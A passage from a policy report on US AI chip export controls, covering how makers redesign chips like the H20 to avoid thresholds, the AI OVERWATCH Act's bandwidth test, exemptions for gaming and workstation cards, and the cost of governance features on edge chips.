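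These figures are for revenue, not profit, and hold only if the maker has chips to spare. When demand exceeds supply, as it has for most of Nvidia's recent flagships, the maker can sell a refused chip to someone else and has little reason to design a second version.

The RTX 4090D is some evidence that chipmakers may redesign a product even to avoid a rule milder than a ban. Nvidia could have kept selling the full RTX 4090 in China if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. Instead, it removed 11% of the cores. But BIS could have responded to the notification by requiring a licence, so Nvidia still risked losing the market. A clearly specified feature requirement would not carry that risk, so chipmakers would probably accept it more readily.

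### Rules against avoidance

A rule with several tests is harder to avoid if a chip is controlled for failing any one of them, as in the U.S. Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act. The H20 would fail the bill's memory test because its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the limit is 1,400. The L20 and L2 would pass all the numerical tests, as their bandwidths are 864 and 300 gigabytes per second.

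Every added test also catches products that nobody meant to regulate. Intel's Xeon Max, a central processor with high-bandwidth memory, has a memory bandwidth above 1,400 gigabytes per second, so a bandwidth limit needs an exclusion for central processors, which the bill includes.

Density tests remain useful against splitting. The bill creates a class of "restricted" chips that includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The H200 is below the density threshold, at 19.45. The hypothetical half of a B200 would be above it, because its density would be over 23 even on the largest die that current machines can print. But a maker can lower a chip's density by shipping idle silicon, as with the H20. A regulator could score everything on the die, including disabled cores, but that would also raise the scores of ordinary chips, such as the H100 with its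 12 spare cores, and penalise manufacturers for selling partly defective dies.

The bill's cutoff also depends on when a chip was first marketed. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 counts as restricted at a TPP of 4,800, whereas an older chip can score up to 21,000 without being restricted if its density is low enough. A maker therefore can't avoid the restriction by launching a new data-centre product at 20,999. The disadvantage is that two equally capable chips can have different legal status because of their age.

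Both bills contain a clause on "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" products. It would have been most useful against the A800, which matched a controlled chip in everything except its links to other chips. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP, so it is less clearly "substantially similar," and a chipmaker would have good grounds to contest the claim that it is. A published margin, such as 10% below any limit, would be more predictable, but chipmakers would design products to fall just below it.

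How quickly regulators can revise a cutoff matters as much as how they word it. Nvidia put the A800 into production within two months, whereas BIS took about a year to close the gap that chip exploited and did not restrict the H20 until more than a year after its release. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to monitor and renegotiate its thresholds, which would probably be slower still. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Commerce could not change the technical limits until 24 months after it sent Congress a required strategy on AI competition. A product that passed every test could stay on sale for at least that long, unless Commerce could use the clause on similar products against it.

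Review before sale would shorten the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule requires notice before anyone ships certain chips to China without a licence, including data-centre chips in the lower group of 3A090. The H20 scored just below that group, so the requirement did not apply to it. Extending the requirement to data-centre chips within 25% of a limit would have covered the H20, L20 and L2, with a few extra filings.

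AMD's experience suggests that officials can judge whether a redesigned chip is weak enough to export. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that AMD had asked the Commerce Department to approve a weaker AI chip for China, and that officials had considered it still too powerful to sell without a licence. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H800* identifies the chip as the Instinct MI309.

If a feature requires new silicon, the chipmaker would need a decision while engineers could still change the design, so a review just before sale would come too late. Software features are easier to add. The H20, for example, has the same die as the H100 and H200, so it probably contains the same security hardware, and a location check developed for those chips could work on it with little extra engineering.

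A feature rule could cover every data-centre product whose die also appears in a covered chip, whatever the product's own score. The A800, H800 and H20 would all need the feature. So would the L20 and L2, because Nvidia uses their dies in the L40 and L4, which 3A090 covers. To avoid the rule, a company would have to design a new die, which takes years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, instead of switching off parts of an old one. Neither the Chip Security Act nor the AI OVERWATCH Act contains a shared-die test.

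## Should inference chips such as Nvidia's H20 carry governance features?

Nvidia's H20 falls outside 3A090 because of its low TPP, yet on some jobs it generates text as fast as the H100, whose TPP is nearly seven times higher. The US government has since restricted the chip by other means, and a bill in Congress would add a memory bandwidth test that covers it. Both measures concern sales, but the case for a governance feature depends on how much inference now matters to AI development and on what a feature could reveal about a chip used mostly to answer customers' questions.

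### How fast the H20 is

Before Nvidia began mass-producing the H20, Patel and colleagues published an estimate that it is over 20% faster than the H100 at inference. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, which called in April 2025 for a halt to H20 sales, took the figure from them, so the two sources count as one piece of evidence.

Later tests gave widely different results. *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, compared single chips. *AReaL-Hex*, by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), published the cost of each generated token, and dividing a chip's hourly rental price by that cost gives its relative speed. *Together with SGLang*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reported how H20s ran the DeepSeek-R1 model at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. The closest H100 figures are in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale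 Expert Parallelism* (2025). LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compared Nvidia's B300 with a newer H20 that has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 96.

| Source | Model | Conversations at once (batch size) | H20's generation speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architects' Tech Alliance | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters, 16-bit | 16 | 110% of an H100 (whole request) |
| Yan and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | Not stated | 95% of an H800 |
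| Zhang and colleagues; LMSYS | DeepSeek-R1 on the H20, DeepSeek-V3 on the H100 | 48 per H20; not stated for the H100 | 33% of an H100 |
| LMSYS | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | 1, on eight H20s | 71% of a B300 |

Yan and colleagues' comparison is the most useful, because they ran the same work on the H20 and the H800, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and memory. The first result comes from an undated trade blog that gives few details. The blog also puts the H20 slightly behind the H200, but that result was calculated, not measured. The DeepSeek comparison is not like for like, because Ant's team ran the model on 16 chips and limited the delay between tokens, while the SGLang team at LMSYS spread it over 72 H100s and simulated part of the technique that speeds up generation.

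Much of the disagreement comes from the number of conversations a chip handles at once. Take a 70-billion-parameter model stored in 8 bits on a single chip. Its output can't exceed what the memory can supply or what the arithmetic units can process, whichever is lower. This gives the following maximum speeds, in tokens per second for all users together:

| Conversations at once | H20 | H100 | H200 |
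|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 69 |
| 16 | 910 | 770 | 1,100 |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 | 4,390 |
| 256 | 2,110 | 12,250 | 14,140 |

The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 (4,000 gigabytes per second versus 3,350), so its output is higher until each chip is handling about 44 conversations at once. By then the H20's arithmetic units are fully busy, and more conversations don't increase its output. Zhang and colleagues saw the same levelling off in practice. When they raised the batch from 32 conversations per chip to 48, output rose only 6%, from 675 to 714 tokens per second.

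Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, expresses the limit as a ratio of operations to bytes read from memory. The H20 can perform about 74 operations per byte and the H100 about 590, so the H20 has the advantage on any job that needs fewer than 74. Liu modelled a DeepSeek-style model running 64 conversations in total on 16 H20s and found that it needed about 11 operations per byte. The model uses only a few of its "experts" (blocks of parameters) for each token, but the 64 conversations together use about 87% of them, so the chips read nearly the whole model to do relatively little arithmetic. Liu calculated these limits and had yet to check them against a full set of measurements.

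Memory bandwidth is also an imperfect guide to inference speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 serving one user with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached only 19% to 31% of the speed its bandwidth should allow. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, the H200, which has better memory, produced 79% more tokens per chip than the H100 at 38 tokens per second per user. In SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B H100 vs H200*, it produced 7% more at 90 tokens per second per user.

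### Two years of changing rules

The US government imposed the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 by letter, without changing 3A090. IFP had recommended such a letter because a separate rule forbids sales for supercomputers in China. That rule defines a supercomputer partly by a speed threshold of 200 × 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second, which takes about 2,700 H20s to reach. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s, which IFP estimated at about 1.3 million chips. To comply with the rule, the companies would have had to split the chips among roughly 500 separate clusters.

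The administration reversed its position in July 2025, when Nvidia said officials had assured it that licences would be granted. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Later that month, Nvidia said that some customers had licences but that the government had not published a regulation on the payments.

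By then Chinese officials, who had summoned Nvidia in July, were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Some Chinese commentators also disliked the resumption of sales. Asia Times quotes a columnist who saw it as a way to maintain the US "technological blockade" by supplying chips good at inference but weak at training. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter to April.

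The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H20 as the previous upper limit on what Chinese firms could legally buy. The January 2026 policy raised that limit to the H200, although Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China. LMSYS reported in August 2026 that H20s were still widely deployed. A requirement for new chips would not apply to those H20s, and would mostly affect AMD's MI308 and later products that also combine fast memory with slow arithmetic.

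### Is inference part of building a model?

ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that US controls focus on training hardware and do not account for reasoning models, agents and automated AI research, all of which depend on inference. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If it writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, it generates 20 times as many tokens as a model that writes only the answer.

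Inference has also become a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer then adjusts its parameters to favour the successful ones. In Yan and colleagues' figures, generating a token with their 14-billion-parameter model on H800s cost about 3.5 times as much as training on one. If a developer trains once on each generated token, generation accounts for about 78% of the combined cost. The share is nearly the same for their two smaller models.

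H20s generated these tokens at about 37% of the H800's cost per token. Yan and colleagues compared three clusters with roughly equal budgets: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mixture of 24 of each. The mixed cluster finished at least 1.49 times as fast as either of the others. *RollArt* (2025) describes the same division of labour.

The two kinds of chip don't need to be in the same building. *StreamRL* (2025) moved generation to 32 H20s in a separate data centre and got 23% to 31% more output for the same hardware cost. Sending updated parameters for a 72-billion-parameter model between the sites would take less than ten seconds over a dedicated 80-gigabit link. A rule that covered only the H800s would not cover the site where the model generates all its training text.

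Large deployments of agents are another concern. In Ant's fastest service tier, each H20 handles 12 conversations at about 35 tokens per second. At that rate, 100,000 H20s could run 1.2 million agents at once, although the operator would need more chips to process their prompts.

The evidence for the industry as a whole is thinner. IFP cites analysts who forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much compute as training by 2026. It also cites a February 2024 estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that inference made up 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips, but this predates reasoning models. Neither figure separates generation for customers from generation for reinforcement learning, the most important distinction here.

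One argument against covering the H20 is that it is poor at pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Yan and colleagues' cost figures imply that an H20 trains at about 11% of an H800's speed, which is worse than its TPP suggests. But developers can still use it for slow pretraining. IFP thinks Tencent may have used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and estimates that this would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 chips. The evidence is fairly weak because it rests largely on Tencent's published code, which mentions H20s in instructions for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

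A harder objection to answer is that most inference is ordinary commerce. Ant's team runs all of the company's inference, and its H20 service has three tiers with different response times, much like any other cloud product. H100s do ordinary work too, and 3A090 covers them, so commercial use alone can't justify an exemption. But governance features on inference chips would mostly collect information about legitimate businesses, so the rule should require them to collect as little as possible.

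Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests combining thresholds on training compute with controls on access to models' inference. That could work for a model kept on its developer's servers, but it would do little about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* defends selling inference capacity to China and argues that crediting the policy to Nvidia's influence is too simple. A government that agreed could still require governance features on the chips, since this wouldn't forbid the sale. In practice, the requirement might have much the same effect as a ban, given how Chinese regulators reacted to the suggestion of tracking in the H20.

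### The bandwidth test in the AI OVERWATCH Act

The U.S. Senate bill would cover a data-centre chip that reaches any one of three figures, whatever its TPP:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second;
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second;
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two added together.

An amendment published by the House Rules Committee in June 2026 contains the same test. The earlier GAIN AI Act also contained it, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. The AI OVERWATCH Act concerns export licences for China and other countries of concern. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), who sponsored it, the bill would put the January 2026 policy into law. Its text would also cancel existing licences and block new ones until the government had sent Congress a strategy on AI competition.

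For flagship chips the test changes nothing. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists memory bandwidths of 2,000 gigabytes per second for the 80-gigabyte A100, 4,800 for the H200 and 8,000 for Nvidia's B100, and all three also exceed a TPP of 4,800. The effect is on products with a lower TPP:

| Data-centre product | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Bandwidth test | 3A090 |
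|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Covered | Not covered |
| AMD MI308 | Below 4,800 | 5,300 | Covered | Not covered |
| AMD MI210 | 2,900 | 1,638 | Covered | Covered by density |
| NEC Vector Engine 30 | 310 | 2,450 | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| Nvidia A30 | 2,640 | 933 | Not covered | Covered by density |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The test covers three chips that a cutoff based on TPP alone would miss, the H20, MI308 and MI210. 3A090 as a whole already covers the MI210, so the fear that the test would add many AI chips looks exaggerated. The risk of covering too much is greater for other kinds of product. For example, NEC's Vector Engine is a card for scientific work such as weather simulation, with a TPP about 2% of the H200's. Officials would have to decide whether the bill's exclusion for central processors applies to it.

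Network switches raise a similar problem. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, which routes traffic between servers, carries 6,400 gigabytes per second in each direction. The June text of the Chip Security Act excludes switch chips, but the AI OVERWATCH Act does not mention them, so their status would depend on whether a switch has a "digital processing unit". That bill also takes its definitions of TPP and performance density from 3A090 but does not define either kind of bandwidth. A rule on governance features could avoid most of these problems by copying the switch exclusion and applying the test only above a modest TPP, such as 1,000.

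IFP also proposed a simpler test that would cover any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that is itself subject to export control. This would require features on some less powerful chips that the bill's test leaves out, such as the V100. Each memory stack on a V100 carries 225 gigabytes per second in about 92 square millimetres, or 2.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the control on separate memory begins at 2.

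Even if Congress passed both bills as written, the H20 might need a licence for China but no security mechanism, because the Chip Security Act relies on 3A090. Commerce could close that gap by adding the bandwidth test to 3A090.

### Chips that keep the model on the processor

The bill's memory test counts only DRAM, so it ignores SRAM, a faster but bulkier memory built into the processor die. The first chip from Groq, a US company that specialises in inference, has 230 megabytes of SRAM and no DRAM, so it would score zero on that test. It can read its SRAM at about 80,000 gigabytes per second. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives 64,000 for a whole server of eight B200s.

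The chip is covered anyway because it performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000. Cerebras' WSE-3, a processor the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of SRAM, has a TPP far above any proposed cutoff. Graphcore's GC200 has a TPP of only 4,000, but 3A090 covers it because its performance density is about 4.9. A cutoff that used only TPP and DRAM bandwidth, with the TPP line at 4,800, would miss it.

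Future inference chips could be harder to cover with a performance cutoff. *SPAD* (2025) simulated changes to the H100 and concluded that text generation needs less arithmetic capacity than the H100 has, which favours separate chips for processing prompts and generating answers. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) also recommends separate chips, with high-bandwidth memory or SRAM for generation and cheaper graphics memory for prompts. A company could therefore build a generation chip with a low TPP to save money rather than to avoid a cutoff.

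Suppose such a chip had a TPP of 1,500 and 500 megabytes of SRAM. 3A090 would not cover it, and without DRAM or very fast links it would also fall below the bandwidth cutoff. But holding a 70-gigabyte model would take at least 140 of these chips, with a combined TPP of 210,000, equal to about 13 H200s. A cutoff applied to whole clusters would therefore be more likely to cover this system than one applied to single chips.

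A regulator could also add a test for SRAM capacity. Capacity would work better than speed, because ordinary processors have small, very fast caches. The H100's main cache holds 50 megabytes, so a threshold of 200 megabytes would cover Groq's chip but not the H100. The rule would still have to exclude central processors, because some of AMD's server processors have more than 1,000 megabytes of cache.

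### Features that fit inference

Usage reports designed for training would work badly on these chips, because a meter that counted only arithmetic operations would show a busy chip as nearly idle. Liu calculates that an H20 cluster generating text for 64 conversations uses only 12% of its arithmetic capacity when it uses 80% of its memory bandwidth. A meter for inference should also count bytes read from memory or, on SRAM chips, measure some other sign of activity.

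Neither count would show what the text was for, because the chip does the same calculations whether it is answering a customer or generating attempts for reinforcement learning. One possible clue is how often the model's parameters are replaced. Reinforcement learning keeps replacing them, often after every round, whereas a commercial service may run the same version for weeks. A report could record how often this happens without revealing any prompts or answers. This clue could mislead, since a developer could send small updates that leave most parameters alone, and a company that serves many models also reloads its chips often.

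Location verification is easier to justify because it reveals nothing about customers. It would suit inference chips that a buyer in Malaysia might resell to China. For an H20 sold lawfully to a Chinese company, confirming that the chip is in China proves very little. An inventory linking each chip to a particular data centre would be more useful for such sales, because it could show whether an operator had exceeded the 2,700-chip limit on supercomputers. But it would require the cooperation of Chinese companies, and their government has given them reason to refuse.

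Operating licences are poorly suited to inference. If a licence lapses during training, the developer loses some time but can usually restart from a saved copy of the model. If it lapses on chips that serve customers, the service slows or stops at once, disrupting businesses that have done nothing wrong. For inference chips, the evidence for location checks and inventories is much stronger than the evidence for any feature that can interrupt the chip.

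## Should gaming and workstation cards be exempt?

The fastest gaming and workstation cards have a TPP above 4,800, the level at which 3A090 covers any accelerator, yet the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act would both exempt them. The exemption is easy to defend for gaming cards but harder for workstation cards, which use the same silicon but have more memory and train models much faster.

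### What the cards score

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, at 3,352 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format, assuming sparsity. The dense speed is 1,676 trillion, so the card's TPP is 1,676 × 4 = 6,704. The older RTX 4090 performs 660.6 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 660.6 × 8 = 5,285. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card for engineers, film editors and AI developers, performs 1,007.6 trillion at 8 bits, according to Nvidia. Its TPP is 8,061, about half an H200's.

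TPP does not capture an important difference between gaming and workstation cards. Nvidia's recent gaming cards multiply 16-bit numbers at half speed when they keep the running total in 32 bits, as developers usually require in training, so the RTX 5090 drops from 419 teraflops to 209.5. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same GB202 chip but maintains its full 503.8 teraflops. Because TPP does not depend on the precision of the running total, the workstation card scores only 20% higher than the RTX 5090, although it is 2.4 times as fast at this kind of arithmetic.

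| Nvidia card | Market | TPP | 16-bit teraflops with 32-bit totals | Memory (GB) | Cards that match one H200 at this arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 3,602 | 113 | 16 | 8.8 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 165 | 24 | 6.0 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 210 | 32 | 4.7 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstation | 5,828 | 364 | 48 | 2.7 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | Workstation | 7,023 | 439 | 96 | 2.3 |
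| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation | 8,061 | 504 | 96 | 2.0 |

The Max-Q is a 300-watt version of the RTX PRO 6000. Enough of them to match one H200 would draw about 680 watts, slightly less than the H200. They would still be worse for large training runs because they have to exchange data through ordinary expansion slots.

### How the rules exempt them

3A090 covers products with a TPP below 4,800 only if they are designed or marketed for data centres, so it does not cover the RTX 5080. The same card would fall into the top group if Nvidia marketed it for data centres.

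Faster gaming cards do fall under 3A090, but their maker can use the notice procedure described earlier instead of applying for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this exception Notified Advanced Computing. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (May 2024) points out that BIS can refuse the exception, and recommends refusing it for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads.

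The two bills have no such safeguard. The RTX 5090 exceeds both the TPP and memory bandwidth limits in the AI OVERWATCH Act, but the U.S. Senate text excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", however fast they are. Huizenga's amendment contains the same exclusion. It also states that the Act does not direct Commerce to require security mechanisms on chips outside "artificial intelligence datacenter use". That phrase is narrower than "use in a data center", so a maker could argue that a card it markets for rendering films in data centres needs no mechanism. CSIS reports that the bill's supporters always meant it for data-centre GPUs.

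Both exclusions also apply to products that contain a covered chip. In 2025 Nvidia announced the DGX Station, a desk-side computer built around a version of its B300 data-centre chip. A literal reading of the exclusion could exempt the computer because Nvidia markets it for offices, even though the chip inside has a TPP far above any proposed cutoff. Commerce could answer that Nvidia designed the chip for data centres, but the wording is ambiguous.

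The RTX PRO 6000 raises a similar question. Its owner can partition it into four separate GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each, which Nvidia recommends for running different AI jobs at once. Partitioning is useful on a desk, but a cloud company would also need it to rent one card to four customers. Nvidia sells a Server Edition with the same chip and amount of memory. Either bill would cover the Server Edition but probably not the workstation edition.

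### The case for exempting gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie think regulators could probably exempt consumer GPUs if they also took reasonable steps to prevent stockpiling. They expect intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors to notice a government or large company using gaming cards on a large scale. They also doubt that enough cards exist for this, and note that the effort becomes more obvious as one buyer takes more of the supply.

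How obvious it would be depends on the size of the cluster. From the earlier estimate of gaming sales, Nvidia sells about 33 million gaming GPUs a year. Suppose 2% of them, or 660,000, are as fast as an RTX 5090. Matching clusters of three sizes at training arithmetic would take:

| Cluster to match | RTX 5090s needed | Share of a year's sales of such cards |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (the line in the draft treaty) | 76 | 0.01% |
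| 760 H200s (about the BIS line for rented computing) | 3,600 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 H200s (a frontier training cluster) | 472,000 | 72% |

Nobody could buy 72% of the supply unnoticed, and those cards would draw 270 megawatts. But buying 76 cards would attract no attention, and 3,600 might pass as stock for a chain of internet cafés. The detection argument is therefore strong for frontier training but weak for small clusters.

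Aarne and Petrie cite the IAPS study for the claim that there are too few cards to stockpile, but its findings are less reassuring. It simulated Chinese efforts to stockpile gaming cards up to 2035 and found that a well-resourced buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions over ten years. That would be enough to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but not to keep up with the frontier. The largest stockpile is an upper bound, because the study assumes heavy spending and broad market access, and its author, Erich Grunewald, expected BIS to react to imports on that scale. Better policy and enforcement could reduce the number of cards by about two-thirds.

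The cards already sold are another reason for an exemption. Aarne and Petrie argue that recalling them would be impractical, so adding features to new cards would do little to stop a malicious user, who could buy an old one. The slow improvement of gaming cards supports this, because a used card stays competitive with new ones for years. Between the RTX 3090 of 2020 and the RTX 5090 of 2025, the TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card rose from 2,278 to 6,704, a factor of 2.9. Over roughly the same period, the TPP of its top data-centre chip rose from 4,992 for the A100 to 40,000 for the B200, a factor of eight, so gaming cards, both used and new, are falling further behind data-centre chips.

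Most governance features would also work badly in home computers. A gaming PC is switched off for much of the day, so a missed location check would mean little. A usage report would record someone's private activity, and an operating licence could stop a game if the internet connection failed. Aarne and Petrie want only specialised AI chips to carry features that can restrict computing, partly to prevent governments from abusing those features.

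These reasons apply less well to workstation cards. Their owners are mostly businesses, which often keep an inventory of expensive equipment anyway. There are also fewer workstation cards than gaming cards. Nvidia's revenue from professional graphics was about $1.9 billion in the year to January 2025, a sixth of its gaming revenue.

### Gaming and workstation cards in AI work

The IAPS study cites news reports that Chinese workshops have rebuilt gaming cards for AI by replacing their memory chips or changing their shape to fit servers. Resellers were also stockpiling the cards. Chinese sellers have since offered RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. The study concludes that Chinese organisations were probably using gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI jobs. It has no count of the cards in use, and no reliable public count seems to exist. Its large numbers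 come from simulations of what buyers could acquire.

Gaming cards attract interest because of their price. In 2024 a high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offered three to six times the peak performance per dollar. The study projected that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. It also projected that demand for gaming cards would depend mainly on whether China could make enough AI chips of its own, since those would probably perform about as well as high-end gaming cards.

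Outside China, Nvidia's driver licence prohibits the use of many gaming cards in data centres. That deters large companies, which depend on Nvidia for support and future supplies, but a private contract is a weak restraint on a buyer who wants to avoid attention. Workstation cards don't need rebuilding for use in data centres. The US cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda have both rented out the RTX A6000, an earlier Nvidia workstation card, so the "workstation" label doesn't keep a product out of data centres.

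Fine-tuning and inference require only a small number of cards. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington introduced QLoRA, a method that let them fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in about a day on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. For inference, the main obstacle is fitting the model into memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Nine RTX PRO 6000s could hold them, with 64 gigabytes left over for users' conversations.

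Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could fine-tune and run models on consumer cards. They consider the threat small because governance features would protect legitimate developers' systems, so these users probably couldn't obtain the parameters of powerful models. But anyone can download the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This weakens their claim that small-scale use is harmless, although it doesn't show that features on gaming cards would help. A location check can't reveal whether someone at home is fine-tuning a model for fraud or for a school project.

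### Ways to narrow the exemption

Limiting the links between cards would make large clusters less efficient without affecting most gamers. Nvidia has already partly done this. The RTX 3090 had a connector for a direct link to a second card, but the RTX 4090 does not, and Nvidia's driver also blocked direct transfers between RTX 4090s through their expansion slots. In April 2024 the US company tiny corp published a modified driver that restored those transfers. A hardware limit would last longer, but engineers could still use training methods that send less data between cards. It would also inconvenience studios that put several cards in one machine, and it would not affect jobs that fit on a single card.

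Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on fast networking or on "generality", meaning a card's ability to run any software its owner chooses. Most buyers would then choose something closer to a games console, which can't easily run arbitrary programs. The tax would fall on students and hobbyists who write their own software, and a determined stockpiler would still pay it.

Purchase limits work only against very large buyers. With a limit of four cards per person, buying 76 cards would take 19 names, which friends and employees could supply, but buying 472,000 would take 118,000 names. PC makers, universities and internet cafés buy in bulk for ordinary reasons and would need exemptions, which front companies could exploit.

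Seller records are cheaper because much of the paperwork already exists. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule, an exporter must state on the commercial invoice whether a product falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b, so a foreign distributor that receives RTX 5090s knows that they are controlled. Aarne and Petrie would add random checks, in which distributors have to document that a sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. If a distributor sold 100,000 cards and diverted 1,000 of them, a random sample of 500 sales would include at least one diverted card 99% of the time. If it diverted only 76, the probability would fall to 32%. The inspector would also have to recognise false paperwork for any diverted card in the sample. Shops would have to keep customers' names, and the records would not track cards after private resale.

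A test of physical design would rely on something an inspector can measure instead of the maker's marketing. The 2023 rule treats the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign that an order to a chip factory probably needs a licence. Memory type would be a poor test for exemption, however, because it would exempt data-centre products such as Nvidia's L40 along with every card in the first table, all of which use ordinary graphics memory. The shared-die test described earlier would be too broad, because it would cover every RTX 4090.

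Memory capacity separates the current products better. A threshold of 48 gigabytes would cover all three workstation cards in the table and none of the gaming cards, but the Chinese workshops have shown that buyers can add memory after the sale. Training speed would be harder to change. A threshold of 300 teraflops at 16 bits with 32-bit totals would lie between the RTX 5090's 210 and the RTX 6000 Ada's 364. Nvidia would have to enforce the gaming cards' half speed in hardware, since a firmware limit might not last. The requirement would burden architects and film editors, so it should be light, such as an inventory or a software location check.

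In 2024, IAPS doubted that any technical definition could stop chipmakers from designing around it, and advised BIS to keep the marketing test for now. A chipmaker could stay under a 300-teraflop threshold by selling a workstation card that runs at 299 teraflops, but that card would be 40% slower than the RTX PRO 6000, whereas under the marketing test the maker gives up no speed. The threshold would also need revision. The RTX 5090 is 27% faster than the RTX 4090, and if later generations improve at the same rate, the top gaming card will exceed 300 teraflops in two generations.

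## What would governance features cost on low-end, edge and mobile chips?

A software location check might add a few dollars to the cost of a cheap chip, while a feature with its own hardware could add 10% or 20% to the price. These chips run AI models in phones or in "edge" devices such as cameras, robots and cars, which process data locally instead of sending it to a data centre. Nearly all public cost estimates are for data-centre chips, so they need adjusting for products that sell for a hundredth of the price.

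### Costs per chip and per product line

| Cost | What it grows with | Effect on a cheap chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design and certification | Number of product lines | Heavy if few units share it |
| Silicon area | Number of chips | The same circuit takes up more of a smaller die |
| Tamper-resistant packaging | Number of chips | Costs nearly as much as on an expensive chip |
| Servers and keys | Partly fixed, partly number of chips and years in use | Low per year, but edge devices last longer |
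| Power and speed | Number of chips in use | Matters more on a battery |
| Paperwork | Product lines, sales and transfers | One form may cover one cheap device |

The extra silicon is probably the smallest cost. Ansari describes a metering design by James Petrie that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. If a finished wafer costs $17,000, the 4 square millimetres they occupy cost about $1. On an edge chip with 10 billion transistors, the same blocks would use up to 4% of its transistors. The designer could include fewer blocks, but that would weaken the scheme, which relies on having many.

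Tamper-resistant packaging is harder to price. Card-payment terminals are a rough comparison. Many sell for a few hundred dollars and contain a wire mesh that makes the terminal erase its secret keys if someone drills through it. But a governance enclosure would have to surround a whole accelerator, rather than the small circuit the mesh protects, and still let the heat out. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a hardened security module only for high-performance data-centre chips.

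A guarantee processor would also sit between the accelerator and everything outside it, and Ansari calls the resulting loss of speed an open engineering question. Security hardware would also draw power. A chip that draws half a watt, for example, would add 0.07% to the power consumption of a 700-watt H200 but 7% to that of a 7-watt camera module.

Certification can continue after the design is finished. Aarne and Petrie propose sending about one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing, including detailed imaging of the chip. If each test cost $2,000 and destroyed the device, testing would add $32 (0.1%) to the cost of each $30,000 accelerator and $2.25 (0.9%) to that of each $250 edge module. If the same rate applied to 1.2 billion phones a year, laboratories would have to test 1.2 million annually.

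Location checks avoid most of these costs on data-centre chips. Nvidia puts a security certificate in every data-centre GPU during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). The GPUs also have the communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* At $1 million, the upper end of IAPS's estimate for several years of operation, a scheme covering 100,000 GPUs would cost $10 per GPU.

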